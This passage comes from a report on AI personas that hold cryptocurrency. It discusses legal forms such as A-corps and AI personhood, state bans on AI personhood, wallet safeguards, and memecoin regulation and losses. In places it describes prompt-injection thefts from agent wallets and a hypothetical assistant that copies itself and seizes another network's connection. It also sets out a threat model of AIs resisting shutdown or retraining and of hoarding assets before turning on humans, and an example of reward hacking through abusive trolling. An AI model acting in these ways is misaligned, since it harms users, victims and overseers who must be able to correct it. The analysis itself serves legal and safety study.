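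One objection is that under the uniform LLC act, which many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, deny that LLC law contains this loophole. The 90 days make more sense as time to find a new member, and an operating agreement is an agreement among members, which makes it an odd basis for a company that has none. Bayern has also suggested that two LLCs could each become the other's only member before the founder leaves both. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

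Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted in 2018 that companies without human controllers were possible and warned that they would prosper first in crime and terrorism. There would be nobody to imprison, and a company's registered identity would let software do business without revealing that it was software. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete to register them.

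A crypto wallet can already receive tokens and pay for some computing without a company. Bayern's LLC would add lawful title and enforceable contracts. Victims could also sue the company, but only until its money ran out.

### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. They argue that it would help prevent the kind of crime LoPucki feared. They start from the difficulty of telling which AI did something. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out smaller models to test nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents visit the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody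 can say which one made the decision or how many separate AIs took part.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which traces an action to a human who may be responsible, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise or reward it. They think the law needs both, because an owner cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does, and fining the owner for harm they could not prevent does not deter it. But a penalty on an AI works only if it reaches whatever has the goal that led to the harm, which could be a model, one running copy of it, or a group of copies that work together.

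A public registry would list every A-corp with its human owners and its public keys. An AI manager would hold a master key and could give other AIs limited credentials, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A bank could check a credential against the registry in a fraction of a second. Anything an AI did with a valid credential would legally be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not blame the AI. Existing law does not allow all of this. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human.

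Control of resources is meant to provide thick identification. An AI needs money and computing to pursue almost any goal, and in this scheme it would get them through an A-corp. A manager who shared the master key with an AI that had different goals could lose everything, so managers would share power only with AIs they trusted. A-corps with careless managers would waste their money and fail. Each surviving A-corp should behave as if it had one set of goals, and the threat of having to pay damages would influence it even if nobody knew how many AIs were inside. For the argument to hold, AIs must act to protect what they need, but they don't have to be conscious or fear anything.

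Arbel and colleagues expect governments would eventually have to make registration compulsory and require businesses to check credentials. They advise against using blockchains, because A-corps depend on public ownership records and government enforcement. Their proposal also does not make the AI the ultimate owner. If Ayrey had set up an A-corp for Truth Terminal, he would own the company, which would own the tokens.

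### Whether losing money would deter an AI

The AI manager is supposed to protect the A-corp's money because it needs the money for its own goals. But the human owner can withdraw the money as dividends or close the company, and an AI that expected to lose its earnings would have less reason to protect them. Arbel and colleagues concede this weakness in a footnote and suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

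Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as a starting point, also weakens the incentive. Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 and considers a project that is equally likely to earn $200,000 or to cause $1 million of damage. If the project goes wrong, the A-corp loses only its $50,000. Its expected wealth with the project is $125,000, so a manager that cared only about resources would go ahead. The project would nevertheless cost society $400,000 on average. Courts can sometimes make owners pay for underfunding a company relative to its risks, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to use this power aggressively. But the power works by putting pressure on humans, and Arbel and colleagues say humans often cannot prevent the harm.

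An A-corp whose income depended on public attention would face even weaker pressure to be careful. Lobstar Wilde's trading fees rose after its mistaken gift, and the market for Spore.fun's tokens mostly rewarded hype. Such an A-corp could survive by being entertaining, and if it were fined, the scandal might bring in more money than the fine cost.

Credentials would not stop prompt injection either. Someone could trick an A-corp's AI into signing a bad payment, much as the attacker used Grok's reply to trick Bankr's software. A $100 limit on the AI's credential would contain the loss, but Bankr's default limit of $500 a day gives nearly the same protection without requiring a new kind of company.

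### A limited legal status for the AI itself

Qu and colleagues consider agents that might keep running after their human operators lose interest or disappear. One option they discuss is limited-purpose legal personality, under which courts could fine an agent, order it to stop doing something, and make it carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it human-like rights. They discuss this option because an agent that has copied itself and changed its own strategies may be hard to trace to a responsible human, and its victims need a defendant that has assets.

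Qu and colleagues worry that full personhood would shield developers from liability. A developer could launch a dangerous agent, take a share of its income, and tell the victims to sue an agent that has no money. They therefore propose making the agent liable in addition to humans, not instead of them. Courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who materially enabled the deployment or benefited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards.

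Freezing the funds may be impossible in the cases where it is most needed. A court can order an exchange to hold tokens sent to it, or order the issuer of the dollar-linked token USDC to block an address, but a court has no similar way to freeze ether in a sealed wallet. A bond is more promising because somebody has to put up the money before anything goes wrong, but a developer who hides from the law is unlikely to post one.

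### Property rights as a way to keep the peace

In 2024, before they worked on the A-corp, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, because this would make humans safer. They had in mind future systems that can carry out long-term plans as well as people can, some of which will probably have goals that humans do not share. Such a system might try to disempower humans before they could shut it down or retrain it.

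Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to open conflict. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Attacking brings 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had from peace.

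Trade can change the result. If it adds 4 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 7, compared with 5 for a surprise attack. An AI has little reason to work for a payment that anyone can take back, so this trade requires property rights and enforceable contracts. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection many animals have, would do little to keep humans safe, because it creates no continuing gains that a war would destroy.

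Trade does not rule out war even in this example. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the two sides also need to trust each other. The AI is also better off at peace only while it gains more from trading with humans than it would by taking their land, energy and computers. The principle of comparative advantage implies that an AI could gain from human labour even if it were better than people at everything, but the principle assumes that the AI cannot simply take what it wants.

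An AI could also use property to prepare for a conflict. It might behave well for years while it saved money, then turn on humans once it was powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with no legal way to acquire wealth would look for less visible ways, whereas courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. They add that other AI-run companies that profited from a stable legal order would have a reason to oppose such an AI. These replies are good while the AI is weaker than the courts and its competitors, but much less so once it is stronger.

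Humans could lose influence without any conflict if AI-run companies came to own most of the economy. Arbel and colleagues expect that profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and say governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This assumes voters would keep control of their governments as the companies grew richer.

Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They consider present systems unlikely to be conscious, and say that even conscious ones would be a poor fit for personhood, partly because they operate in swarms. Arbel and colleagues see those swarms as a reason to create a new legal form. Owning property also doesn't require consciousness, since companies do it. The argument that trade would keep peace between humans and AI systems matters little for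 present-day personas such as Truth Terminal, which doesn't threaten that peace and received its tokens as gifts.

### State laws against AI personhood

In 2022 Idaho became the first US state to pass a law denying personhood to AI. The law says that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" (Liebman 2026). It does not mention property, so its effect on ownership depends on what personhood means. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two theories. Under the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, so Idaho's law would bar an AI from owning even a single token. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of rights and duties, and something can have a few of them without being a person, so Idaho could still allow an AI a narrow right to hold property.

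Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, plants, weather and other listed things. The Utah Code's definitions (2024) apply the ban to courts, the Legislature, local lawmaking bodies, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. They also define legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other person, which would rule out giving AI a status modelled on a company's.

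Utah's text does not mention ownership by an AI either. A court that declared a chatbot the owner of a wallet would probably violate it, although a lawyer could argue that one right is not the same as a person's "rights and obligations". A 2023 North Dakota bill would have prevented this argument by also barring "any right personhood entails", and it would have denied personhood to corporations too. Liebman reports that legislators removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person".

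Tennessee's law also uses a definition, excluding AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page *HB 849* (2025). The exclusion affects ownership only where a statute gives a property right to a "person". Corporations and other organisations still count as persons, according to LegiPlex's *Senate Bill 837*.

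Under the Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469*, the law would not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including digital assets. The bill would attribute assets generated by, managed by or "otherwise associated" with an AI to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. AI systems also could not serve as company officers, directors or managers. The official summary for legislators, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* by Strohacker (2025), also lists a ban on owning property. The sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts should be able to blame the human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind". A Missouri bill would also bar AI from holding title to digital assets, as Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*.

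| State | Measure | Explicitly bars ownership? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | No | Enacted |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | No | Enacted as a definition only |
| Utah | 2024 law | No | In force since May 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | 2026 law | No | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Yes | In a House committee in April 2026 |
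| Missouri | Senate Bill 859 | Yes | Senate committee hearing in March 2026 |

The status of Ohio's bill comes from the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. Missouri's regular session ended in May, so any bill that had not passed by then would have to be reintroduced. Oklahoma's House approved a related bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently did not become law. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), a legislator named Maynard talks of bringing back new versions of some of his AI proposals. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

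The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such measures because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It recommends that bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. A legislature can repeal a ban at any time, but an expiry date would force it to reconsider.

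### What a ban would change for a wallet

If a human holds the private key, the laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee change almost nothing. An AI could not own the tokens before these laws, and the laws do not determine which human or organisation owns them. The keyholder can still spend the tokens, and a foundation can still own them.

These laws may not stop Bayern's company or an A-corp either, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only run it. Arbel and colleagues note that Tennessee already lets organisations register even if software carries out their governance. The state's 2026 law can coexist with this because it excludes the software, not the organisation, from the definition of a person.

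Ohio's bill could change more, because it would assign the assets to someone. xAI developed and deployed Grok, so a court applying the bill could attribute the balance in Grok's wallet to xAI, or to Bankr if it treated Bankr's wallet software as the relevant AI system. For a persona like Truth Terminal, the operator would be the obvious choice, but the bill does not rank the operator above the developer of the underlying model. It also does not specify whether "attributed" means full ownership or only responsibility for matters such as tax and damages. A broad reading could even disrupt a human-run foundation, if a court attributed its tokens to the bot's operator.

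The bill's ban on AI managers would block A-corps formed in Ohio and probably companies like Bayern's. But courts usually judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the place where it was formed, so a founder could avoid the ban by registering in another state, as LoPucki's warning about migration suggests.

If a court applied Ohio's bill to a sealed wallet like TEE_HEE's, it could attribute the ether to the makers, and a tax authority might then tax them on it. Without a key to the wallet, the makers couldn't sell the ether to pay the tax.

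## Who decides how the money is kept and spent

The people and programs that can sign payments decide what happens to a persona's money, regardless of who legally owns it. The holders of that power differ greatly across the main cases.

| Case | Source of funds | Who holds the keys | Who approves spending | Who can freeze or recover funds | What outsiders can see | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
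| Truth Terminal | A grant, then gifts of tokens | Ayrey, then a multisig wallet with unnamed keyholders | Ayrey, after talks with a committee | The keyholders can refuse to sign | Balances, transfers and Ayrey's posts | Ayrey or the foundation |
| Grok's wallet | Mainly creator fees | Unclear; Privy keeps one fragment | Bankr's software, acting on Grok's posts | Bankr can block payments | Balance and transfers | Probably xAI, and DRB holders if the price falls |
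| Lobstar Wilde | Pash's $50,000, gifts and creator fees | Software that Pash set up | The agent | Pash can stop the agent | Balance, transfers and Pash's retrospective | Pash, and LOBSTAR holders if the price falls |
| Neuro-sama | Subscriptions and Bits | No keys; Twitch pays Vedal | Vedal | Twitch can suspend the account | Subscription counts but not payouts | Vedal |
| AI Village | Donations | No keys; a fundraising site pays the charity | The charity | The site, before it pays out | The total raised | The charity |
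| TEE_HEE | Gifts of ether | A sealed program | The program | Nobody, though the makers could unplug the machine | Balance, code and attestation report | Unclear; the ether may be stranded |
| Spore.fun | Token launches | Sealed programs | The agents | Developers could stop an agent or change its code | Balances and transfers | Mostly token buyers |

In the cryptocurrency cases, most of the rules were made after the money arrived. Truth Terminal's account gave out a wallet address on 12 October 2024, Ayrey announced the multisig wallet 46 days later, and the foundation followed in January. Bankr first blocked Grok's commands after a user had got the chatbot to send them some ether. Spore.fun's developers planned a rule for shutting down failed agents in advance, but had to write the defences against snipers during the experiment. A blockchain address can receive millions of dollars before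 anyone has thought about rules, whereas Twitch and the charity fundraising sites had rules beforehand because they handle money for many people and need to know whom to pay.

Outsiders often influenced what happened to the money without having any right to it. GOAT's buyers got Truth Terminal to endorse the token, and DRB's holders helped recover tokens they did not own. Spore.fun gave token holders more influence by letting them vote on new agents' traits, although the developers could have ended the votes. By contrast, xAI probably had the best legal claim to Grok's wallet but played no visible part in running it.

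### Limits on what the software can send

Pash's agent was trying to send about $300 of LOBSTAR when it transferred 52 million tokens. A $500 cap per payment in the wallet software would have blocked the transfer. A cap in the agent's written instructions might not have worked, because the agent was treating the transfer as only the tokens it had just bought. The software would also need a daily limit, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise send the same $441,788 in 884 payments.

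Marino and Juels mention another agent, AIxbt, that sent an attacker $100,000 of ether after a command injection attack, in which someone inserts commands into a system's input. A daily limit of $500 would have kept most of that ether in the wallet. Dollar limits are less reliable for memecoins, because someone can push down the price in a thin market so that more tokens fit under the limit. An operator can guard against this by also limiting the share of any token that can leave the wallet in a day, for example to 1%.

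A list of approved recipients would have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet, since the attacker's address would not have been on it. Such a list suits an agent that pays only for computing, but it would have ended Lobstar Wilde's act, which consisted of paying strangers.

Delays give someone time to cancel a payment. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes, so a one-hour delay would have left time to cancel the transfer before he could sell. But the agent had been stalled for more than six hours before Pash noticed, so Pash could have missed a one-hour window too. A one-day delay would have been safer for large payments. Delays also work only if someone watching has the power to cancel. DRB's holders might have spotted a pending transfer from Grok's wallet, but only Bankr could have stopped it.

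Separate wallets for delegated and unsolicited funds are the easiest of these controls to set up. Lobstar Wilde mistook its whole balance for its latest purchase. If software had moved the strangers' tokens to a second wallet that the agent could not use, the balance left in the first would have roughly equaled that purchase. Pash would also have known whether his own money or the traders' fees paid for the outdoor tasks. The main drawback is that moving tokens could look like legally accepting them. An operator can reduce that risk by stating publicly that the second wallet is only for safekeeping.

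The choice of asset affects whether stolen money can be recovered. Issuers of dollar-linked tokens such as USDC can block an address and in some cases, as Marino and Juels point out, confiscate the funds. A persona that keeps its reserves in such a token therefore has some chance of getting stolen money frozen if the thief hasn't already swapped it for another asset. However, the issuer can also freeze the persona's own wallet.

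### People who have to agree

Requiring several signatures protects against theft and lost keys. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any given key during a year, and the chances are independent. A wallet with one key has a 5% annual risk of theft. If the wallet instead requires signatures from three of five keys, the risk falls to about 0.12%, and the holders can lose two keys without losing access to the money. The assumption of independence is weak, because all five keyholders may use the same flawed software.

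Requiring a second signature, from a human, would have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet. But keyholders who trust one another can agree to break a promise as easily as one person can, so the requirement would not have kept Ayrey to his word. Truth Terminal's funds had been in a multisig wallet for almost two months when the wallet's Fartcoin was sold, apparently before he had published the governance statement he promised.

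An independent trustee could have questioned Truth Terminal's purchases of GOAT while Ayrey owned GOAT himself, and could have refused the bot's later offers to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. To be independent, a trustee should own none of the tokens, receive a fixed fee in ordinary money and be protected from dismissal by the operator. A trustee would also add fees and slow down decisions. American trust law generally requires trustees to diversify, so unless the trust's terms said otherwise, a trustee who took control of $43 million of memecoins would normally have to start selling them, even though many of the people who sent them did not want them sold.

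Outsiders also need some way to check that the controls exist. Meta says its shopping agent, Muse, needs the user's approval for every transaction. Amazon blocked it anyway, and *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) explains that a shop cannot see whether the user really approved. Multisig wallets are easier to check because the ledger often shows how many signatures a wallet needs, although it does not show whether the addresses belong to different people.

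### What the audience loses

These controls can drive away the people whose attention brought in the money. GOAT's price plunged when traders suspected that a human had written one of Truth Terminal's posts. Lobstar Wilde was funny partly because nobody checked its payments to people who begged for money. It would have been less funny if Pash, an engineer, had approved each gift, because he would have been deciding who got the money.

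The audience does not need the agent to control all the money, though. Pash could have given it a wallet with $5,000, refilled once a day, and required his own signature to spend the rest. The agent could still have insulted beggars and paid ten people $500 each to go outside, and no mistake could have cost more than $5,000 in a day. Neuro-sama's success suggests that some audiences do not care whether an AI controls its own money, since its viewers pay a channel that openly belongs to Vedal. Memecoin traders may be harder to satisfy, because many of them are betting on the story of an independent machine.

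### A policy for $200,000 of unwanted tokens

Suppose a stranger sends an operator's bot 20 million tokens, worth $200,000 at a market price of one cent. The token trades in one pool, which holds 10 million tokens and $100,000.

The operator should first keep the bot from talking about the token by filtering its name out of the messages the bot reads and the posts it publishes. The operator should also avoid any website advertised in the token's name or description. Some unsolicited tokens are sent to lure recipients to pages that ask them to sign a permission, which lets a thief empty the wallet.

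The operator should next publish the holding on a permanent page, with the address, the number of tokens, the date, and a statement that nobody requested or endorses them. The page should show what the tokens would likely sell for beside their paper value, and list any that the operator or staff own. A plain entry gives the token some publicity, but less than a post by the bot would, and the sender will probably advertise the transfer anyway. The operator should then move the tokens to a separate wallet that needs two signatures, ban staff from trading them, and set a date for a decision.

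Under the standard pricing rule, and ignoring fees, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Money raised | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Return the tokens | None | None until the sender sells |
| Sell everything at once | $66,700 | Falls by 89% |
| Sell 100,000 tokens a day for 200 days | Up to $198,000 | Falls by 2% a day unless new buyers restore it |
| Donate to a charity that sells at once | $66,700 for the charity | Falls by 89% |
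| Keep the tokens | None | None |

Returning the tokens can reward the promoter who sent them, though it seems the cleanest choice. If news of the gift has led other people to spend $100,000 on the token, the pool now holds 5 million tokens and $200,000. A promoter who gets the 20 million tokens back can sell them for $160,000, compared with $66,700 before those people bought. A return therefore works best within hours of the gift. The sending address may also belong to an exchange that keeps its customers' tokens together, and the returned tokens might never reach the person who sent them.

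An immediate sale takes money from the pool and leaves everyone else, including some people who bought because of the bot, with tokens worth about a ninth of their former price. A slow sale lowers the price less, but new buyers must supply the $198,000 at about $990 a day for more than six months, and few memecoins hold people's interest that long. Announcing the sale lets holders sell first, which is fairer to them but worse for the operator. A private sale, such as Truth Terminal's, postpones the problem until the new owner sells, unless the contract or the token's code prevents that sale.

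Donating tokens removes the operator's profit but doesn't protect buyers, because the charity has to sell the tokens to benefit from them. The price of Shiba Inu fell by a third when Buterin gave his coins away, before the relief fund had sold them. Later that month he destroyed most of the coins he had left. Destroying tokens avoids a sale and ends the recipient's conflict of interest, but it helps no charity and lets the promoter advertise a smaller supply.

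The promoter wants the tokens kept. Each one-cent rise in price would add $200,000 to the tokens' paper value, so people would have reason to suspect any favorable remark the bot made about the token, even if the operator never meant to sell.

The best policy is one the operator publishes before any tokens arrive. It could promise to return tokens within a day if the sender is identifiable and the price has not moved, and otherwise to sell them and give the proceeds to a named charity. Promoters profit from such gifts mainly when the recipient keeps the tokens, so a credible promise to sell would remove much of their motive. The first few promoters might not believe the promise, and people who bought their tokens would lose money when the operator sold.

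### Memecoins under US law

Securities law would impose few requirements on the operator in this example. In the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, published on 27 February 2025, SEC staff took the view that typical memecoins are not securities. They relied on the Howey test, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case, which requires that people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. The staff reasoned that memecoin buyers do not pool money to build anything and that their hopes of profit depend on market sentiment. Promoting a coin on social media and getting it listed on exchanges would probably not count as the effort the test requires, and promotion is the main thing an AI persona can offer a memecoin.

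The SEC staff said that federal securities laws therefore do not protect people who buy or hold memecoins. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) add in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that this puts most memecoins beyond the SEC's fraud enforcement and leaves open who will oversee them.

The staff statement had no legal force. In March 2026 the SEC replaced it with a formal interpretation, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, agreed to follow it. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) describes the interpretation as binding on both agencies, though a later administration could change it. Courts still apply the Howey test for themselves.

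The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) classifies memecoins as "digital collectibles", the same category as trading cards, but classifies Shiba Inu as a "digital commodity" because the SEC considers it part of a working crypto system. A collectible does not become a security because its creator receives an automatic royalty. The same reasoning should apply to the fees that reached Grok's and Lobstar Wilde's wallets.

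A memecoin can still come under securities law if its issuer sells it with promises of work that should make buyers a profit. Detailed promises, with milestones, staff and funding, are more likely to have this effect than vague ones. The promises must come from the issuer or someone acting with the issuer, and buyers must receive them before or at the time of the sale. Ayrey's statements about governance therefore would not have made GOAT a security, assuming he had no part in issuing it. But a persona's operator who launches a token and publishes a careful plan for spending the proceeds may take on more legal duties than one who publishes a joke, so operators have a reason to stay vague about the information buyers need most.

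Tokens that an issuer gives away for nothing in return also do not meet the Howey test, because the recipient has not invested money. The SEC and CFTC do not extend this treatment to tokens that people receive for a service, such as reposting an issuer's message. An unsolicited gift to Truth Terminal would normally qualify, but not a transfer that depended on the bot posting about the token. That condition alone would not make the transfer a securities sale.

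### Fraud and promotion rules that still apply

Memecoin fraud remains illegal under other laws, as the SEC's staff acknowledged. The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in the sale of commodities, and memecoins could count as commodities under the 2026 interpretation. In 2021 the CFTC sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee, accusing him of secretly buying tokens, recommending them on Twitter and selling as the price rose. The CFTC could bring a similar case against an operator who used a bot to make the recommendations. The case would be harder if the bot had praised the token unprompted, because the CFTC would need to show that the operator acted dishonestly or recklessly.

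The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive advertising. Its Endorsement Guides say that endorsers should disclose connections to a seller that their audience would not expect and that might affect their audience's trust in the endorsement. Free products can count even if the seller asked for nothing in return, so an unsolicited gift of tokens could too. The FTC revised the guides in 2023 to cover endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. When Truth Terminal posted about tokens it held, its wallet was public, but many people who read a post will never look up the wallet.

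### EU rules

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers memecoins without requiring a finding that they are securities. Its rules for most such tokens have applied since 30 December 2024. Anyone who offers a token to the public generally must publish a white paper describing the token and its risks, and must keep the marketing fair and clear. Offers worth no more than €1 million over a year need no white paper, and tokens given away free are also exempt. A promoter loses these exemptions by announcing a plan to have the token listed on a trading platform. The rules are hard to enforce against anonymous issuers like GOAT's.

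MiCA's ban on market manipulation is more relevant to an AI persona's operator. Among other things, it prohibits taking a position in a token, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. An operator who let a bot praise a token in the bot's wallet and then sold the token would come close to this description, but the ban would apply only if a regulator treated the bot's post as the operator's opinion. The ban also covers only tokens that a trading platform has admitted or been asked to admit, so it may not reach a new memecoin that trades only in an automated pool.

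### The CFTC and autonomous agents

The CFTC's role may grow. In August 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, told staff to explore rules for crypto markets under the agency's existing powers, in case Congress did not pass the CLARITY Act, which would create a legal framework for digital assets (Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026)). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that he was pressing ahead in October, after Congress had failed to legislate before the midterm elections.

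On 28 October the CFTC held a public forum with a session on autonomous agents. CFTC Chair Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on its owner's ether and spends them on groceries. He asked whether the developer of such a program would have to register, who would be responsible for its actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Current rules are based on the assumption that regulators can identify each participant in a market and its role. Selig expected agents to give small traders better tools for managing risk, but warned that they might make unexpected choices, make the same trades at the same time and act too fast for regulators to monitor easily. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice, according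 to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

Selig was raising questions, and the refrigerator is an easier case because it has an owner who bought it, supplied the ether and wants the groceries. Lobstar Wilde had such a person for the first $50,000 but not for the later gifts and fees. A regulator looking for the customer behind Grok's wallet would find a user who had asked for a token name, a company that had never asked for a wallet, and thousands of traders with no claim on the balance.

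## What can go wrong, and how strong the evidence is

Many people have lost money on tokens linked to AI personas, and strangers have tricked AI systems into giving assets away. The evidence for both risks is strong, but it is weaker for three others: that income from attention encourages provocation, that nobody pays when a persona causes harm, and that a persona with its own money can keep operating without a sponsor. Some of these five risks would also arise with delegated funds, where a person gives an AI system a budget to spend for that person's own purpose.

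| Risk | Evidence | Would it arise with delegated funds? |
|---|---|---|
| Token buyers lose while promoters and insiders gain | Strong for the losses, weaker for the AI's part in them | No, unless someone also sells a token |
| Income from attention rewards provocation and persuasion | Mixed | Only if the system's task is to win attention |
| Strangers change what the system holds or does | Strong | Yes, but usually with fewer attackers and few unwanted gifts |
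| Nobody pays for harm | Mixed | Less often, because the funder is easier to identify |
| The system keeps running or hires people without a sponsor | Weak so far, but growing | Rarely, because the funder can usually stop paying |

### Buyers' losses

A memecoin earns nothing, so traders can take out only what other traders put in, minus fees. Early buyers, promoters with free tokens and anyone who collects trading fees can therefore profit even if most buyers lose.

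*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) estimated the profit or loss of 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 AI projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal. It counted unsold tokens at market prices. By the end of February 2026, 62% of the wallets had lost money and 28% had gained. Together, the wallets had a net loss of $191.7 million. The top 1% of the winning wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. These figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion.

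As a group, holders of Truth Terminal's token did better than most. They had a combined net gain of $24.1 million, although 54% of them had lost money and only 36% had made any.

Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so they counted a gift of tokens as a purchase at that day's price. An insider who received $1 million of free tokens and sold them for $1 million would seem to have made nothing. The study therefore probably understates what insiders gained. The same method makes Truth Terminal's own wallet appear to have lost money, although most of its tokens were free. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the losses.

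The AI's contribution is harder to determine. The tokens fell 93% on average from their peaks, while Solana's currency fell 54% at its worst during the study. But Donald Trump's memecoin, which has no AI behind it, did about as badly, and a celebrity evidently attracts buyers as well as a chatbot does. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective*, reports that two-thirds of the 1.48 million wallets that bought it had lost money by the end of June 2026. Their losses came to $3.81 billion, while Trump disclosed $636 million in earnings from the coin.

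Organised traders are often among the first to buy new tokens. Kamat (2026), in *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun*, examined 166,098 token launches over two weeks in June 2026 and found 1,012 groups of wallets that repeatedly bought early in the same launches. Kamat cautions against simple conclusions about what this buying causes. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* studied memecoins that had risen fast. Of those whose promoters eventually dumped their holdings or abandoned the project, 62.9% had earlier shown signs of fake trading or of small purchases meant to push up the price.

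Traders seem to have done better more recently, but the figures may leave out many losses. Loke, in *Pump.fun Traders Are Making a Comeback*, calculates that 73.3% of the wallets trading on Pump.fun in April 2026 made a profit, up from 30.1% in June 2025, and that fewer than 1% lost more than $1,000. Loke counts only completed sales, so a trader who made $50 on one token and still held nine worthless ones could count as having made a profit. For March 2026, Loke's method gives 30% of wallets a loss, whereas an analysis in Protos' *Over 50% of Pump Fun token traders lost money this month, report* puts the share at 50.6%. Loke also suspects that many losing traders had left, since the number of active wallets fell by about two-thirds between May and December 2025.

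The median loss on the token of ai16z, the largest project Yu and colleagues studied, was $3.93. Defenders of memecoins can still say that buyers chose to gamble and mostly staked small sums. That defence is fair when someone spends a few dollars on a joke token, but poor when buyers believe that an AI is investing on their behalf. In a separate sample of ten prominent AI investment projects, Yu and colleagues found only three that actively traded with pooled money, and they could not confirm that software had made even those trades without human help.

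### Rewards for provocation

Creator fees depend on trading, and people trade a persona's token more when they are talking about the persona. A post that shocks readers may therefore earn more than one that helps them. This could influence what the model writes, if it learns what gets a reaction, or which posts the operator publishes, if the operator chooses them.

Marino and Juels give the example of an agent that is told to maximise retweets on X and could find that abusive trolling works best. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not want. Reward hacking requires some feedback about results. Ayrey trained Truth Terminal on old conversations, and Pash described Lobstar Wilde's personality in text files, so neither method by itself taught the model which posts made money. An agent that reads the replies to its posts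 may still adapt to them.

An operator can produce a similar effect without changing the model. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts are outrageous. If the operator publishes drafts at random, one post in 20 will be outrageous. If the operator generates 20 drafts for each post and publishes the most outrageous, 64% of posts will be. Readers would think the model had become extreme, when the operator had only changed how it selected drafts. Human entertainers also learn that outrage sells, but they can't generate 20 versions of each remark for a few cents and attribute the chosen one to a machine.

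The main cases give this theory only partial support. Lobstar Wilde's fees rose after it mocked beggars and made an absurd mistake. But an error in Truth Terminal's training data made it crude before anyone sent it a token. After it became rich, Ayrey filtered its conversations about crypto and his company worked on making it more cooperative, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

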